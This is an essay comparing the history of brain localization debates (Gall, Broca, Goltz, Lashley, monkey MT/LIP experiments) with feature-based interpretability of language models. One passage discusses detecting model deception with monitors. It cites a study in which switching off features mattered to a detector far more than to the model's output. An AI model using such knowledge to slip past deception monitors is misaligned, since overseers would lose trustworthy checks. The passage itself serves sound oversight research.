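# Localized and distributed function in neuroscience, and what the debate suggests for feature-based interpretability

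## What does it mean to say where a function is?

Localization of function is the claim that an ability depends on, or is produced by, one identifiable part of a system. On a distributed account, many parts produce the ability together and none produces it alone. Neuroscientists have argued for about two hundred years over which account describes the brain, and new evidence has moved opinion in both directions. Researchers who study the insides of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) now have a similar argument about whether a behaviour such as recalling a fact or refusing a request belongs to one component of the model or to many.

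Part of the difficulty is that the word "in" is ambiguous. A scientist who reports that motion perception is in a certain brain region may have recorded from that region, silenced it or stimulated it, and each method supports a different claim.

### Parts of a brain, parts of a transformer

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons. How often it fires depends on what the animal is seeing, doing or remembering. The cortex is the folded sheet of neurons on the outside of the brain. Anatomists divide it into areas that differ in structure, connections or what makes their neurons fire. Recording means placing electrodes in or near neurons and measuring their activity while the animal does something. Recordings can now be large. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* draws on 3,566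 neurons from a single area in two monkeys. A lesion is damage to part of a brain, and a drug that stops neurons from firing has a similar but temporary effect. Experimenters can also pass a weak current through an electrode to make the neurons around its tip fire.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a feed-forward block, or MLP. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write a layer like this, leaving out some rescaling:

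$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position in the text, then copies information from those positions to the current one. An MLP neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of the MLP block. One set of its weights measures how strongly some pattern is present in the residual stream, and another determines what the neuron adds to the stream in response. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the components' outputs, and researchers can ask how much each component contributed. They can also switch a component off (ablation), which is the counterpart of a lesion, or add a chosen vector to the stream (steering), which is the counterpart of applying current through an electrode.

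### Four claims in one sentence

"Function F is in part P" can mean that P is active during F, so that someone could detect F by observing P. It can also mean that F fails without P, that activating P produces F, or that P does nothing but F.

Researchers call P necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Driving P is close to a test of sufficiency, but weaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, whereas driving P leaves the rest of the system able to contribute. Claims about activity also differ in strength. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what information a state carries, whether the rest of the system could use it in that format, and whether the system does use it. For example, signals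 leaving the eye contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before anything can act on that information.

Experiments on monkeys judging moving dots show that some of the four claims can be true of a brain area when others are false. The monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift the same way while the rest move at random, and reports the direction of drift with an eye movement. In the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, most neurons fire more for one direction of motion than for others. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), firing builds up as the evidence for a choice accumulates.

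Some of the activity in MT predicts the monkey's decision but has no influence on it. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials, voltage changes that reflect the input to a patch of cortex as well as its output. They scored how well the strength of these signals predicted the monkey's choice, with 0.5 as chance. Between 30 and 70 hertz, the score in MT was 0.517, which is tiny but reliable. After a drug had silenced the local neurons, it was 0.518. Since the signal remained when the patch could no longer send anything out, it cannot be what drives the decision. However, the monkeys then needed a larger share of the dots to move together to do as well as before. Their judgments therefore depend on MT, though an observer could easily have picked the wrong signal there as the reason.

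The results for LIP are different. Earlier work had found that stimulating its neurons nudges choices towards the target those neurons represent. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, two of them trained on the dots. Over the first hundred trials, every monkey chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the five-hundredth, even though the neurons were still silent. The team concluded that "Causation does not imply necessity". The LIP on the other side was intact and may have taken over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monkeys could make these decisions without LIP altogether.

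Electrical stimulation of MT shows that neurons can be active and tuned to the feature an animal is judging without driving its behaviour. In *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys. At one site, the current shifted the animal's judgments as much as if another 38.7 percent of the dots had moved in the neurons' preferred direction. At another site in the same animal, the neurons also strongly preferred one direction, but the current had no significant effect. The neurons at this second site were sharply tuned to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' views that the brain uses to work out depth. Most MT neurons have some disparity tuning, and stimulating disparity-tuned sites can shift judgments of depth, so the claim that MT is exclusively for motion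 is false.

A chat model may, for example, decline to answer a question about a film or a footballer it knows nothing about. In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues identified a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that is active on the names of such unknown entities. A feature here is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. When the team steered the model strongly along this direction, it declined nearly every question about an unknown entity.

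Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked what the feature does at the strengths it reaches on ordinary text. They paired a question about an unknown entity with a matched question about a known one, copied the feature's value from the unknown case into the known case, and measured how much of the behaviour came with it:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rate of declining with the copied value} - \text{normal rate of declining}}{\text{natural difference between the two kinds of question}}$$

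A score of 1 would mean that the copied value reproduces the whole difference. The actual score was a small fraction of that, and the model declined more often only when the feature was pushed beyond its natural range. So the feature is active at the right moments, and driving it hard produces the behaviour, but there is little evidence that it accounts for the behaviour when the model runs normally.

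Che and Li then tried a cruder direction, the average activation for unknown entities minus the average for known ones, and also ran the test in reverse by removing the "unknown" value. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, installing the value had a strong effect and removing it a weak one, so the direction could drive the behaviour but wasn't necessary for it. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect and installation a weak one, so the direction was closer to necessary but couldn't drive the behaviour by itself. The Llama result would make sense if several components held the same information, because any one of them would be enough and the others could make up for its loss. The Gemma result would make sense if several components had to act together, because losing one would disrupt the behaviour and supplying only one would achieve little. Redundancy like that in the first case seems common. In a preliminary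 check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, switching off a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it.

A direction in a model's activations can also contain readable information without steering the model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the researchers could read from the residual stream whether a digit was being carried in a sum. But pushing the stream along the direction they used to read the carry raised the model's preference for the answer with the opposite carry no more than equally large pushes in random directions did. As they rightly note, the carry may still matter to the model in some other form.

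Exclusivity is the hardest of the four to establish, because it is a claim about everything else the part might do. Necessity does not imply it. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss wrecks a language model, and in one model with 70 billion parameters they needed only three. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of them masked, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three. The model needs those neurons to name the capital, but it also needs them to use language in general, so we would not say that the fact is stored in them.

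*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes the closest example of exclusivity without driving, a feature in Gemma 2 whose strongest responses are overwhelmingly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the output, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in a later layer showed the opposite pattern. Amplifying it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most were words for hair.

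### How big is a part?

MT serves both motion and depth, so it is false that MT is only for motion. Within MT, neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns that run down through the cortex. DeAngelis and Newsome had data on both motion and depth judgments from two of their monkeys. In one monkey, stimulating columns with weak disparity tuning shifted judgments of motion but had little or no effect on judgments of depth, while stimulating columns with strong disparity tuning shifted judgments of depth but had little or no effect on judgments of motion. In this monkey, then, it was nearly true that some columns were only for motion, even though it is false of MT as a whole. In the other monkey, stimulating disparity-tuned sites shifted motion judgments as readily as stimulating other sites, so this division between columns is not a fixed feature of MT.

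The literature commonly locates functions at four scales. The largest is the area, which roughly corresponds to a layer in a model. The smallest in common use is the single cell, or a single MLP neuron in a model. A direction in population activity is, in a sense, between these two. If an experimenter records a hundred neurons at once, their firing at any moment is a point in a hundred-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern of activity with fixed proportions across the neurons. A function can correspond to one direction even when the neurons that contribute to it are scattered over the whole area. The fourth scale is the circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. A circuit may be small, or it may run through half the system.

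*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) observes that brain mappers use "part" for a cell, a local assembly of cells or a distributed network. If the word is used this broadly, almost any finding counts as localization, since the entire cortex is also a part. A claim of localization has content only when it names a scale and the part is small relative to the system that contains it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that no single level of description is the correct one, because the useful level depends on what the researcher wants to do. That seems right about explanation, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because once the scale is fixed, whether a given column affects judgments of depth is a matter of fact.

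### Local on which axes?

There is a further complication, and two neurons are enough to show it. Write their firing as a pair of numbers, and suppose that some stimulus makes both fire equally, giving the pattern (1, 1). Described neuron by neuron, the response is distributed: each cell carries half of it. Now describe the same activity with axes turned by 45 degrees, so that one axis, u, runs along the line where the two neurons fire equally and the other, v, runs at right angles to it. The new coordinates are

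$$u = \frac{1+1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41, \qquad v = \frac{1-1}{\sqrt{2}} = 0$$

The whole pattern now lies on one axis, though nothing in the tissue has changed. Turning the axes can also make a local pattern distributed. The pattern (1, 0), where only the first neuron fires, is fully local on the original axes but becomes (0.71, 0.71) on the turned ones. Whether a pattern is local or distributed depends on the basis, the set of axes used to describe it.

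The neurons' own axes are special because injury kills individual cells. Losing the second neuron turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which changes only one coordinate on those axes. On the turned axes, the same loss halves the reading on u and puts a false reading on v. But a third neuron that receives input from both cells can add their signals, so it can respond to u as easily as to either cell alone. For whatever reads the signal, u may be the more natural unit.

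Any single pattern can be made local by rotating the axes, so we learn nothing about one pattern from the fact that it is local in some basis. Locality starts to be informative when one fixed set of axes makes a great many patterns simple at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such axes by learning to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a direction that can put some weight on every unit in the layer, so a learned feature can be distributed over hundreds of MLP neurons and still be local in the dictionary, where it is a single entry. The dictionary normally has more entries than the layer has dimensions, so its axes overlap a little instead of meeting at right angles, which is the idea of superposition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*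 that the method yields a basis, but not necessarily the only one people could interpret. A single dictionary entry also does not guarantee a single cause of behaviour, as the unknown-entity feature showed.

Feature-based interpretability is research that explains a model by splitting its activity into features and tracing how they affect one another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions of the dictionary approach: that concepts correspond to directions, that only a few are active at a time, that a network can therefore hold more of them than it has dimensions, and that a sparse dictionary can recover them. Researchers want to know where a function is for practical purposes, which require different senses of "where". Someone who monitors a model for signs of deception needs a feature that is reliably active when the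 model deceives. It would help if the model also used that feature, but a feature that is useful to a detector may matter much less to the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that reads truth-related signals in a model told to give false answers. Switching off features that mattered only to the detector flipped 6 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with up to 27 percent for features that the model's output was also sensitive to. Someone who edits a model, say to remove a dangerous skill, needs a part that the skill depends on and that does little else, or the edit will damage other abilities. An auditor who wants to certify that a model lacks some harmful capacity has the hardest task, because even good evidence about one feature does not rule out a second route to the same behaviour elsewhere in the network.

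## Why did nineteenth-century neurologists place functions in parts of the cortex?

In 1784 the physiologist Georg Prochaska thought it likely that different mental faculties used different parts of the brain, but he considered the existing guesses about which part did what "extremely improbable" (Young, *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, 1970). For much of the time between then and 1900, the leading view was that the cerebral hemispheres, the two large halves of the brain that the cortex covers, work as a single undivided organ. By the end of that period, most physiologists agreed that the cortex consists of distinct areas with distinct functions.

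### Gall's organs of the mind

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a physician who studied in Vienna, noticed as a boy that the schoolmates who memorized most easily had large, prominent eyes, and he later saw the same thing in fellow students at university. He came to believe that the brain is a collection of separate organs, one for each talent or inclination, that a stronger faculty has a larger organ, and that the skull follows the shape of the brain beneath it. According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, he placed an organ of verbal memory in the frontal lobes directly behind the eyes, where an enlarged organ would push them forward. He went on to study people with any marked trait in schools, jails and asylums. The practice later became known as phrenology.

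Young argues that Gall could form hypotheses with this method but not test them: "He could find supporting observations, but he could not falsify it." Gall started from people with a conspicuous trait and looked for something unusual about their heads, which he could usually find because the skull had twenty-seven supposed organs. To test his claim about the memory organ, he would have had to predict from people's eyes how well they memorised, without already knowing, and then count how often he was wrong.

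Serendip, an educational website, argues in its history of the field that Gall's logic was sound and only his assumptions were flawed, which seems too generous. A real correlation between a talent and a bump on the skull would have been useful even if nobody could explain it, but collecting confirming cases doesn't establish one. Gall had also settled his main principles before he looked closely at brains. He published them in 1798, and his colleague Johann Spurzheim recalled that Gall had not yet begun to examine the brain's structure by 1800.

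### Flourens removes the hemispheres in slices

Pierre Flourens, a French physiologist, experimented on living animals instead of studying skulls. Earlier experimenters had damaged the brain through a small hole and couldn't tell exactly what they had destroyed. Flourens uncovered the whole part he meant to remove, took it out and watched how the animal behaved. He published his main results in 1824.

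One of Flourens's findings counted directly against Gall, who had made the cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back of the brain, the organ of "amativeness", or sexual love. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* recounts that animals moved about as if drunk after Flourens damaged their cerebellum. The cerebellum did have a function of its own, but that function was coordinating movement. Flourens therefore also localized functions in the parts of the brain below the cerebral hemispheres.

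Flourens found no such localization in the cerebral hemispheres. As he cut away successive slices, perception, intellect and will declined together. The loss depended on how much tissue he removed, not on where he removed it. The animal might recover if enough tissue was left, but removing all of it abolished these abilities permanently. Flourens concluded that the hemispheres act as a whole, much as Karl Lashley would argue about the rat's cortex a century later.

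Gall objected that Flourens's procedure "mutilates all the organs at once", as quoted by Serendip. If a hemisphere contained ten organs side by side and an experimenter shaved off successive layers across all ten, every faculty would weaken together, just as Flourens saw. His result therefore fits both localized and distributed function, and only cuts confined to different places could have distinguished between them. Flourens also believed on philosophical grounds that the mind is indivisible, and he generalised freely from simpler animals to humans. Even so, his conclusion met no serious challenge until 1861, according to Gamboa's *Goltz against cerebral localization* (2020).

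### A patient who could say only "tan"

A few French physicians still defended one part of Gall's doctrine, that speech depends on the frontal lobes. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud argued for it from autopsies. In April 1861 his son-in-law, Ernest Auburtin, promised to abandon the idea if anyone produced a patient who had lost speech but whose frontal lobes were intact. He could explain patients who still spoke despite frontal damage by saying that the damage had missed the crucial spot. Only the first kind of patient could refute his claim, but that still made it testable in a way that Gall's doctrine had never really been.

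Days later Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital near Paris, received a dying man named Leborgne, who had been there for twenty-one years. Leborgne answered almost every question with "tan, tan", and when people failed to understand his gestures he lost his temper and swore. He understood nearly everything. When Broca asked how long he had been at Bicêtre, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger. He could also tell the time from a watch, and he could move his tongue freely. Broca invited Auburtin to examine him and make a prediction before the autopsy. Auburtin predicted damage that had started in a frontal lobe.

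In the paper he wrote after the autopsy, Broca explained what the damage in patients like Leborgne could show about localization. If damage anywhere in the hemispheres could abolish speech, speech had no specific location, and other faculties probably had none either. If the damage always fell in the same convolution (a fold of the cortex), that would establish that faculties were localized by convolution. If it always fell in the same lobe but in different folds, faculties belonged to regions rather than single folds.

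Leborgne died on 17 April. His left hemisphere had a cavity the size of a hen's egg, and the damage included parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, the cortex buried between them and some of the striate body, a deeper structure. His brain weighed 987 grams, almost 400 below average. To find where the disease had begun, Broca looked for the greatest loss of tissue, which was in the rear half of the third frontal convolution. Leborgne had lacked only speech for ten years before paralysis slowly spread through his right arm and leg. From this history, Broca inferred that the disease had stayed in the frontal lobe for those ten years before it reached the striate body.

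Broca knew that his argument took many steps of inference from one badly damaged brain. He called it "extremely probable" that speech depends on the frontal lobes, but only possible that it depends on one convolution. He more firmly rejected a fixed spot under a bump of the skull, because Leborgne's damage lay much further back than in most earlier cases. The damaged areas could still all lie along a single long convolution.

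In November Broca presented a clearer second case, the brain of Lelong, a man of eighty-four who had lost his speech after a stroke a year earlier. The lesion was small and sharply bounded, and Broca found it in "exactly the same seat" as Leborgne's (quoted in Hektoen International, 2021). *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgery, reports twelve more patients over the following years, with damage on the left. Later neurologists contested the exact site, and *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) reports that scans of the two preserved brains only partly support Broca.

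The difference between left and right was the strongest evidence against Flourens's view. If only the amount of damage mattered, an equally large lesion on the right should have abolished speech too, but it usually didn't. The English neurologist Hughlings Jackson, in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874), wrote that a patient can speak perfectly well however extensive the damage to the right half of the brain. He allowed for rare patients in whom the sides were reversed, but in them too, damage to one half was enough to abolish speech.

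### Current through the cortex

Broca had assumed, like most of his contemporaries, that the convolutions "are not motor organs", so he attributed Leborgne's paralysis to the striate body. Experimenters had pricked and cut the cortex without causing movement, so thought seemed to depend on the hemispheres and movement on the structures below them.

In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied electric current to the exposed cortex of dogs, some awake and some under anaesthetic. At certain small spots the current produced specific movements on the opposite side of the body, and at others it did not. When they removed tissue from the effective spots, the corresponding limbs grew weak. Their experiments refuted the beliefs that the cortex cannot be excited and that it has no part in movement. The results were also hard to reconcile with a uniform cortex, in which all spots should do much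 the same thing.

In the same year, Jackson reached a similar conclusion from epileptic seizures, some of which spread over the body in a regular order. According to Grundfest, in *The Different Careers of Gustav Fritsch*, Jackson inferred that the brain must have a motor area whose layout accounts for that order. Because neither result depended on the other, their agreement is more persuasive than a second experiment on dogs would have been.

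The obvious objection was that nobody knew how far the current spread. *Localization of Functions in the Cerebral Cortex*, a notice from 1883, describes experiments by the French physiologist Bochefontaine in which an excitable spot could stop responding after about half an hour, while a previously unresponsive spot began to produce the same movement. He proposed that the current was acting on nerve fibres beneath the cortex. Removing the cortex at the same spots weakened the limbs, which partly answered the objection, but the surgery could also cut those fibres. David Ferrier in England and Hermann Munk in Berlin regularly combined stimulation and removal.

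### The dog and the monkey

Friedrich Goltz, a physiologist at Strasbourg, agreed that the parts of the hemispheres were not all equivalent, but he denied that they contained small, sharply bounded centres. In his early experiments he drilled into dogs' skulls and washed out brain tissue with a jet of water. His critics thought this method hopelessly crude, but Gamboa shows that the crudeness was deliberate. Goltz reasoned that if the cortex contained separate centres, a haphazard method would destroy different centres in different dogs and so produce different deficits. In one publication he drew on 51 dogs treated in the same way, and their lasting symptoms were much alike.

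Goltz also counted a lost ability as evidence only if the loss was permanent and appeared in every case, because the operation might have disturbed tissue far from the wound. But if an ability survived, he took that to refute any theory that had placed it in the missing part. His opponents held that vision depended on the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, so he later removed both from a dog. The dog still steered around obstacles and avoided sheets of white paper on the floor, and it resisted moving when blindfolded. Goltz concluded that it could see but could not recognise what it saw.

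Goltz and Ferrier both brought animals to the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881. Goltz said that he had removed most of the grey matter from both hemispheres of his dog's brain, including all the supposed motor and sensory areas. The dog was clumsy but not paralysed, and it could still see and hear to some degree. Ferrier answered that the structures beneath the cortex might be enough for a dog to do these things, and that nobody should draw general conclusions from one species. He then showed two monkeys. He had destroyed the left motor area of one in January, and seven months later it still could not use its right arm. When the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot saw this monkey, he exclaimed "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!"). The other monkey did not react when someone fired percussion caps close to its head.

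*Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, an 1882 reprint of *The Lancet*'s report, records that the dog struck onlookers as fairly intelligent, although Goltz had described such dogs as demented. Perhaps it had more brain left than he supposed. The two men agreed to have the dog and the paralysed monkey killed under anaesthetic, and a committee of physiologists and anatomists took the brains for examination.

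The committee confirmed that Ferrier's lesion was confined to a limited part of the frontal and parietal cortex. The damage to Goltz's dog was much less extensive than expected, according to *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory*. Spectators at the congress had already noticed that large areas of cortex survived, including at least parts of what Ferrier regarded as motor centres. But the dog had lost more cortex than the first published pictures suggested. In *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain* (1883), Langley complained that the preliminary report's woodcuts, which the committee had not seen before publication, showed a thick mass of scar tissue as healthy cortex.

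Goltz had brought the dog to London as evidence against a motor centre, but it had kept part of its motor cortex, so its ability to walk was not a counterexample. The committee had examined only one dog, however, and Goltz continued his experiments. In 1892 he reported on dogs from which he had removed the entire cerebrum, one of which lived for eighteen months. He still found signs of the abilities that his opponents had assigned to the cerebrum. These dogs are better evidence than the one in London, because they show that a dog can walk without a cortical motor centre. But they don't show whether an intact dog uses one, and they are weak evidence about monkeys or people, in whom similar damage had lasting effects.

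### Centres, connections and Jackson's warning

In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke argued that only simple sensory and motor functions, not whole faculties, have their own places in the cortex. He described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. Their damage typically lay in the upper part of the left temporal lobe, well behind Broca's area. In Wernicke's model, this temporal area holds the sounds of words, the frontal area holds the movements for saying them, and fibres connect the two. Language as a whole arises from the interaction between these areas and has no centre of its own. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* credits this model with effectively ending the search for places that house whole faculties.

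The model also predicted a disorder that a theory of centres alone would not. If a lesion cuts the fibres between the two areas but leaves both areas intact, the patient should still understand speech, because the temporal area works, and speak fluently, because the frontal area works. But the sounds of words can no longer guide the movements of speech, so the patient should sometimes produce wrong words and wrong sounds. Neurologists now call this conduction aphasia (aphasia is a loss or disturbance of language caused by brain damage). In 1885 Ludwig Lichtheim added that such patients should find it especially hard to repeat what they hear, and this difficulty became the classic sign of the disorder. By 1897 the English neurologist Bastian was arguing that damaged connections might also cause some typical cases of lost speech and writing.

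If cutting a connection can disturb speech, the injury need not be where anything is stored or produced. Hughlings Jackson had made a more general version of this point in January 1874. He accepted that the rear of the left third frontal convolution was the part most often damaged in speechless patients, but he refused to place speech there. He wrote that locating "the damage which destroys speech" and locating speech are "two different things".

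Jackson reasoned from what patients who had lost speech could still do. By "speech" he meant making statements, whether aloud or silently to oneself. A man who has lost it cannot say or write that gold is yellow, yet he readily understands the sentence when someone else says it. Jackson argued that the words must therefore survive somewhere in the man's brain. He supposed they survived in the undamaged right half, which could use words automatically but could not build a statement from them. He thought this was also why a speechless patient may swear when annoyed, as Leborgne did.

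## Why did Lashley conclude that memory was spread across the cortex?

Wernicke had explained language by the connections between areas, and by the 1920s many American psychologists explained all learning in a similar way. They supposed that an animal that learns to respond to a light gains a path through its nervous system from the eye to the muscles, like a telephone exchange connecting two callers. If they were right, a cut in the right place would break the path and erase the habit. Karl Lashley, a psychologist who worked mainly with rats, set out to trace such paths, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*. He searched for about thirty years without finding a place where a cut would erase a habit.

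### Rats, mazes and lesions

Lashley published his main evidence in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). He used three mazes, with one, three and eight blind alleys. In the hardest, maze III, the correct route alternated between right and left turns. He destroyed part of the cortex in some rats before they had seen a maze, and measured how fast they learned. Other rats learned the maze before he damaged their cortex, and he measured how much of the habit they kept.

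Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes the procedure for the second group. A rat ran maze III five times a day until it had made ten errorless runs in a row. After a ten-day break, it relearned the maze to the same standard, which gave Lashley a baseline. He then operated, waited another ten days and trained the rat again for up to 150 runs. Afterwards, he sliced the brain and calculated the percentage of the cortex he had destroyed.

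In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), Lashley and Wiley listed the correlations between lesion size and performance, which they measured by errors where possible. A correlation of 1 would mean that errors rose in perfect step with lesion size, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

| Blind alleys | Learning after the operation | Keeping a habit learned before it |
|---|---|---|
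| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | not listed |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The 0.30 has such a wide margin of error that the true value may also be zero. Brain damage also made hard mazes disproportionately harder. Maze III was 6.5 times as difficult as maze I for intact rats and 20.6 times as difficult for operated rats.

The position of the lesion seemed to matter little. When Lashley grouped the rats by the part of the cortex he had damaged, the same amount of damage slowed learning roughly equally in each group. The groups differed by 13 percent on average, which he attributed to chance. Lashley and Wiley later conceded that the difference might be real, because he had tested few animals and many of the lesions overlapped.

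They therefore repeated the learning experiment with 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones, in new mazes with four to sixteen blind alleys. The average correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.72. Even rats that had lost less than a tenth of the cortex made about one and a half times as many errors as intact rats. Larger lesions did go with more errors, but a correlation of 0.72 leaves nearly half of the variation between rats unexplained. For example, two rats in the longest maze had each lost 29.4 percent of the cortex, but after the first run one made 501 errors and the other made 7,163.

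### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley summed up his results in two principles, which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* reproduces in abridged form. Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part of a functional area to carry out, sometimes less efficiently, the functions that would be lost if the whole area were destroyed. Mass action limits this capacity. If the parts of an area are not specialized for different components of a complex function, the function's efficiency falls in proportion to the amount of damage within the area.

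Both principles apply within a functional area, but Lashley left open how large the area is. He thought equipotentiality varied from area to area. He also thought it probably held only for association areas (cortex not directly devoted to sensation or movement) and for functions more complex than simple sensation or coordination. He took the area for the maze habit to be the entire cortex.

Lashley accepted that some functions are localized. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he wrote, "Specialization of functions in the cerebral cortex is an indisputable fact." A rat trained to choose between a bright and a dark alley lost the habit if he destroyed its visual cortex, but kept it if he damaged any other area. He reported that even in the maze, lesions had to exceed about 15 percent of the cortex to seriously disturb a complex habit, and a simpler habit could survive the loss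 of 50 percent.

Lashley argued that memory "is not a function of individual cells" and belongs to the total mass of tissue. He had also made long, thin cuts that separated one cortical area from another while destroying little tissue, and the rats rarely showed any symptoms. The most capable rat he studied, with an IQ of 309 on his own battery of ten tests, had such a cut running the length of each hemisphere. If habits were paths through the cortex, those cuts should have impaired the rat's performance.

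In his 1950 paper "In Search of the Engram", Lashley reviewed the search for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. He wrote that he had learned a good deal about where the trace was not, but nothing directly about what it was. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output.

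### How four local cues could produce the same curve

In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter offered an explanation of Lashley's results that didn't require distributed memory. A rat in a maze can see the openings, feel the walls, smell the floor and sense its own turns. If each of these abilities depends on a different part of the cortex, a small lesion takes away one source of guidance and leaves the others, while a larger lesion is likely to take away several, so the rat makes more errors. If the cues are about equally useful, the position of the lesion hardly matters. Lashley would then have seen both mass action and equipotentiality even if every function had its own place in the brain. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, discusses the charge that Lashley had picked the worst possible task.

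A small calculation shows how well this works. Divide the cortex into four quarters, each of which handles one cue and nothing else. Suppose that each cue is usable at half of the junctions, independently of the others. If at least one of the rat's remaining cues is usable, it turns the right way. Otherwise it guesses, and is wrong half the time. With $k$ cues left, the chance of an error at a junction is

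$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{2} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

Multiplying by the number of junctions gives the average number of errors per run.

| Cortex destroyed | Cues left | Errors per run, 8 junctions | Errors per run, 1 junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

Destroying each additional quarter of the cortex doubles the errors, whichever quarter it is. A plot of errors against lesion size would show a smooth, steepening curve. (Lashley's own data also suggested an accelerating curve. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone calculated that the rate of learning in maze III varied with the sixth power of the remaining cortex.) The difference between easy and hard mazes also appears. Destroying half of the cortex adds 0.75 errors per run in the long maze but only 0.09 in the short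 one, where ordinary differences between rats could easily hide the increase.

However, the local account makes predictions that a distributed one does not. If the maze offers only one usable cue, losing the relevant quarter should reduce the rat to guessing, while losing the other three should have no effect. If a rat is already blind, removing the quarter that handles sight should do no further harm.

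Lashley already had evidence against the second prediction. Blinding trained rats did not disturb the maze habit, but destroying the visual cortex abolished it, even in rats that had been blind throughout training. He and a colleague named Ball also tested whether the rats relied on their sense of movement. They cut the sensory pathways of the spinal cord and removed outside cues once the rats had found their bearings in the starting box. The rats still ran the route without difficulty.

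This rules out the simplest version of Hunter's objection, in which the visual cortex contributes only sight, but it doesn't rule out local functions in general. The visual cortex, or tissue near it, might do a second, equally local job that helps in a maze, such as keeping track of the animal's position. Damage below the cortex is another possible cause. Lashley and Wiley acknowledged that they could not make large lesions without injuring deeper structures, and in rats the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, lies directly beneath the rear part of the cortex.

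Lashley's results on brightness are harder for Hunter to explain, because only one sense is useful in that task. Among rats that lost the habit after damage to the visual cortex, those with larger lesions needed more practice to relearn it, with a correlation of 0.72. Among rats that first learned the task after the operation, the correlation was only 0.08. The lesions therefore seem to have weakened a stored habit without affecting the ability to see brightness or learn about it. This is good evidence that the habit was stored across the visual cortex, and it is much stronger than the maze evidence that memory is spread across the whole cortex.

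### Position did matter in the maze

Lashley's own records suggest that the cortex was not uniform. When Thomas reanalysed the retention data for maze III, he found significant losses in rats with lesions of only 9.7 to 11 percent, all of them in the parietal and occipital region towards the back of the cortex. Among rats with slightly larger lesions, up to 14.9 percent, the five with damage in that region made significantly more errors than before the operation, while the four with little or no damage there did not.

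Four rats are too few to show that damage elsewhere was harmless. The size of the damage also mattered within the sensitive region, since rats that lost less than 5 percent of the cortex there showed no deficit. But some rats kept the habit after losing as much as 31 percent of the cortex, and most of the parietal region had survived in these rats. Lashley noticed this but dismissed it because the same region had survived in many rats that lost the habit. As Thomas pointed out, that shows only that other regions matter too, not that they all matter equally.

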